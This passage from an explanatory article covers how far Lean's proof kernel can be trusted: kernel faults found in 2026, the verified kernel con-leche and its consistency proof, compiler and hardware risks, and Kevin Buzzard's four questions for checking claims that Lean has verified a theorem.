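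In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, criticizes the whole approach. He wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Soon afterward, the independent checker Nanoda caught the faults that Selsam found and the main kernel had missed, although Selsam was deliberately looking for faults.

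Paulson's main complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. In set theory or simple type theory, one can construct recursive functions and data structures from a few axioms. This work happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot lead to a contradiction. Lean builds many of these constructions into the kernel as rules, and the July fault was in one of them. Paulson cites Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of theft over honest toil. In August Breitner announced a tool that does some of this work for Lean, using five basic data types to construct all the others that users define.

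### What the search shows about consistency

De Moura describes the Collatz fault as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory. The fix supports this, because it made the kernel enforce a rule the theory already had. If the theory were inconsistent, some proof of a contradiction would follow all the rules. Every correct kernel would accept that proof, and the developers would have to change the rules.

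The searches of July and August did not turn up such a proof, but this is only weak evidence that the theory is consistent. Someone who wants Lean to accept a contradiction will try the easiest method, and a programming mistake is probably easier to find than an inconsistency in a theory that logicians have studied for years. A search that succeeds by finding a programming mistake has not tested the theory. Suppose a person thinks there is a 1% chance that the theory is inconsistent, and a 10% chance that the search would find a contradiction if there was one. When the search finds none, the 1% falls only to about 0.9%.

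Carneiro's model is much better evidence. It shows that any contradiction in Lean's theory would give a contradiction in ZFC with finitely many inaccessibles. Measurable cardinals are a far stronger assumption than these inaccessibles, so Silver's failure to refute them also supports the consistency of Lean's theory. But Carneiro's proof is about the theory as he described it on paper, and someone still has to show that the kernel implements that theory. His lean4lean project aims to prove this formally. At the beginning of August, its consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, the kind of definition involved in the July fault.

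The summer's discoveries also show that a clean record can mislead. The kernel seemed reliable for years partly because nobody had searched it for errors as thoroughly as AI systems now can. If AI systems become equally good at finding contradictions in theories, set theory's century without a known contradiction may also prove to be weaker evidence of consistency than it seemed. The comparison is imperfect because set theorists have a detailed picture of what their axioms describe, whereas the kernel's record came mostly from ordinary use.

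### A kernel with a proof of its consistency

At the end of July, Breitner set out to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. Breitner then turned to con-leche, a kernel with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude models wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

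The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche never accepts a contradiction. The proof covers the kernel's actual algorithm rather than only the theory on paper. With eight threads, the verified kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

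The consistency proof has to assume that the set theory is consistent. De Moura does not name this theory but describes the model as following Carneiro's, which uses ZFC with n inaccessibles for each finite n. Breitner and Claude could not have avoided an assumption of this kind. If Lean proved without one that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, and con-leche can in principle check every proof in Lean's theory, then that theory would prove its own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out unless the theory is inconsistent.

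HOL Light, a proof assistant with a much weaker theory and a kernel of only about 400 lines, is an earlier example. In 2006 its creator, John Harrison, used it to verify a detailed model of its own kernel, leaving out the rules for introducing definitions. He could prove in HOL Light that its theory minus the axiom of infinity is consistent. To prove the full theory consistent, he had to add an axiom that provides a larger infinite set.

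Paulson recommends HOL Light to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and calls Candle, a verified version of it, the ultimate choice. Candle's developers proved it sound, including its rules for definitions, down to the machine code that the processor runs. They used a related proof assistant, HOL4, and also had to assume that a large enough universe of sets exists, which HOL4 cannot prove.

With all three systems, a user who accepts the proof has to trust a stronger set-theoretic assumption instead of the kernel's code. This is a clear gain for someone who already believes in inaccessible cardinals. Someone who doubts them still learns that con-leche can accept a contradiction only if the set theory is inconsistent or something outside the kernel's algorithm goes wrong.

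There is also some circularity, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. If that kernel has another fault, it may have accepted an invalid proof. This is unlikely to have happened by accident, and users can reduce the risk by checking the proof with nanoda or another kernel. Checking it with con-leche would help less, since an unsound kernel might accept an invalid proof of its own soundness.

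### Compilers and hardware

A correct kernel can still give wrong answers if the compiler translates it incorrectly or the code it depends on is faulty. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a bug of this kind in one of Lean's basic text-handling functions. The firm's researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug made Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct, although the kernel's own logic was not at fault.

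To guard against such errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche from Lean into Rust. The result, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows con-leche's algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to share a fault, so a proof that both kernels accept is probably not exploiting a compiler error. But a mistake in the set-theoretic assumption would affect both kernels, because they share a consistency proof.

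Since October, Lean has included a command that checks a project with the official kernel and four others. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, instead of giving a wrong answer without warning. Running the check again on another machine is a simple test for random hardware errors, which are unlikely to produce the same false result twice.

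These checks are becoming harder to run as AI-generated proofs grow. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and some Lean users have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura acknowledges that the current method of using external kernels does not scale to projects this large.

### Buzzard's four questions

A kernel cannot determine whether a formal statement is the one a mathematician meant. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, Kevin Buzzard asks four questions about any claim that Lean has checked a theorem. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and the second is whether the code compiles. The other two, in Artificial Wasteland's paraphrase, are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel also accepts it.

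Buzzard's example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but an expert would notice at once that it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Understanding the formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

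A valid proof of the classification is extrinsic evidence, of the kind Gödel described, that its definitions are correct. A mistake in the definition of one of the groups would probably make the classification false, so no valid proof would exist. But the evidence is limited, because some mistakes make a theorem easier to prove, for example by turning it into a statement about objects that do not exist.

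Sometimes the formal code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper's title or abstract. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October, Buzzard found about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard stresses that nobody has yet applied all four tests to many of these results, but he has no reason to think the results would fail.

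Compiling a proof can also take more memory than a personal computer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A person without such a machine has to rely on someone else's report that the proof compiles.

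In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI system can prove a given formal statement using any argument that works, so its success does not show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to OpenAI's written proof. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing.

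This matters to anyone who wants to learn from or reuse the written argument, but it does not undermine the formal theorem, which depends only on the formal statement and the Lean proof. The impossibility result also concerns a method that would work for every text, and an expert can often resolve the ambiguities in a single statement.

Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, asked Buzzard's questions about its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. But two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the other files now used the axiom of choice, which the site's pages did not list. The pages also contained thirteen statements that were stronger than what the files proved, and adding more kernels would not have found these errors.
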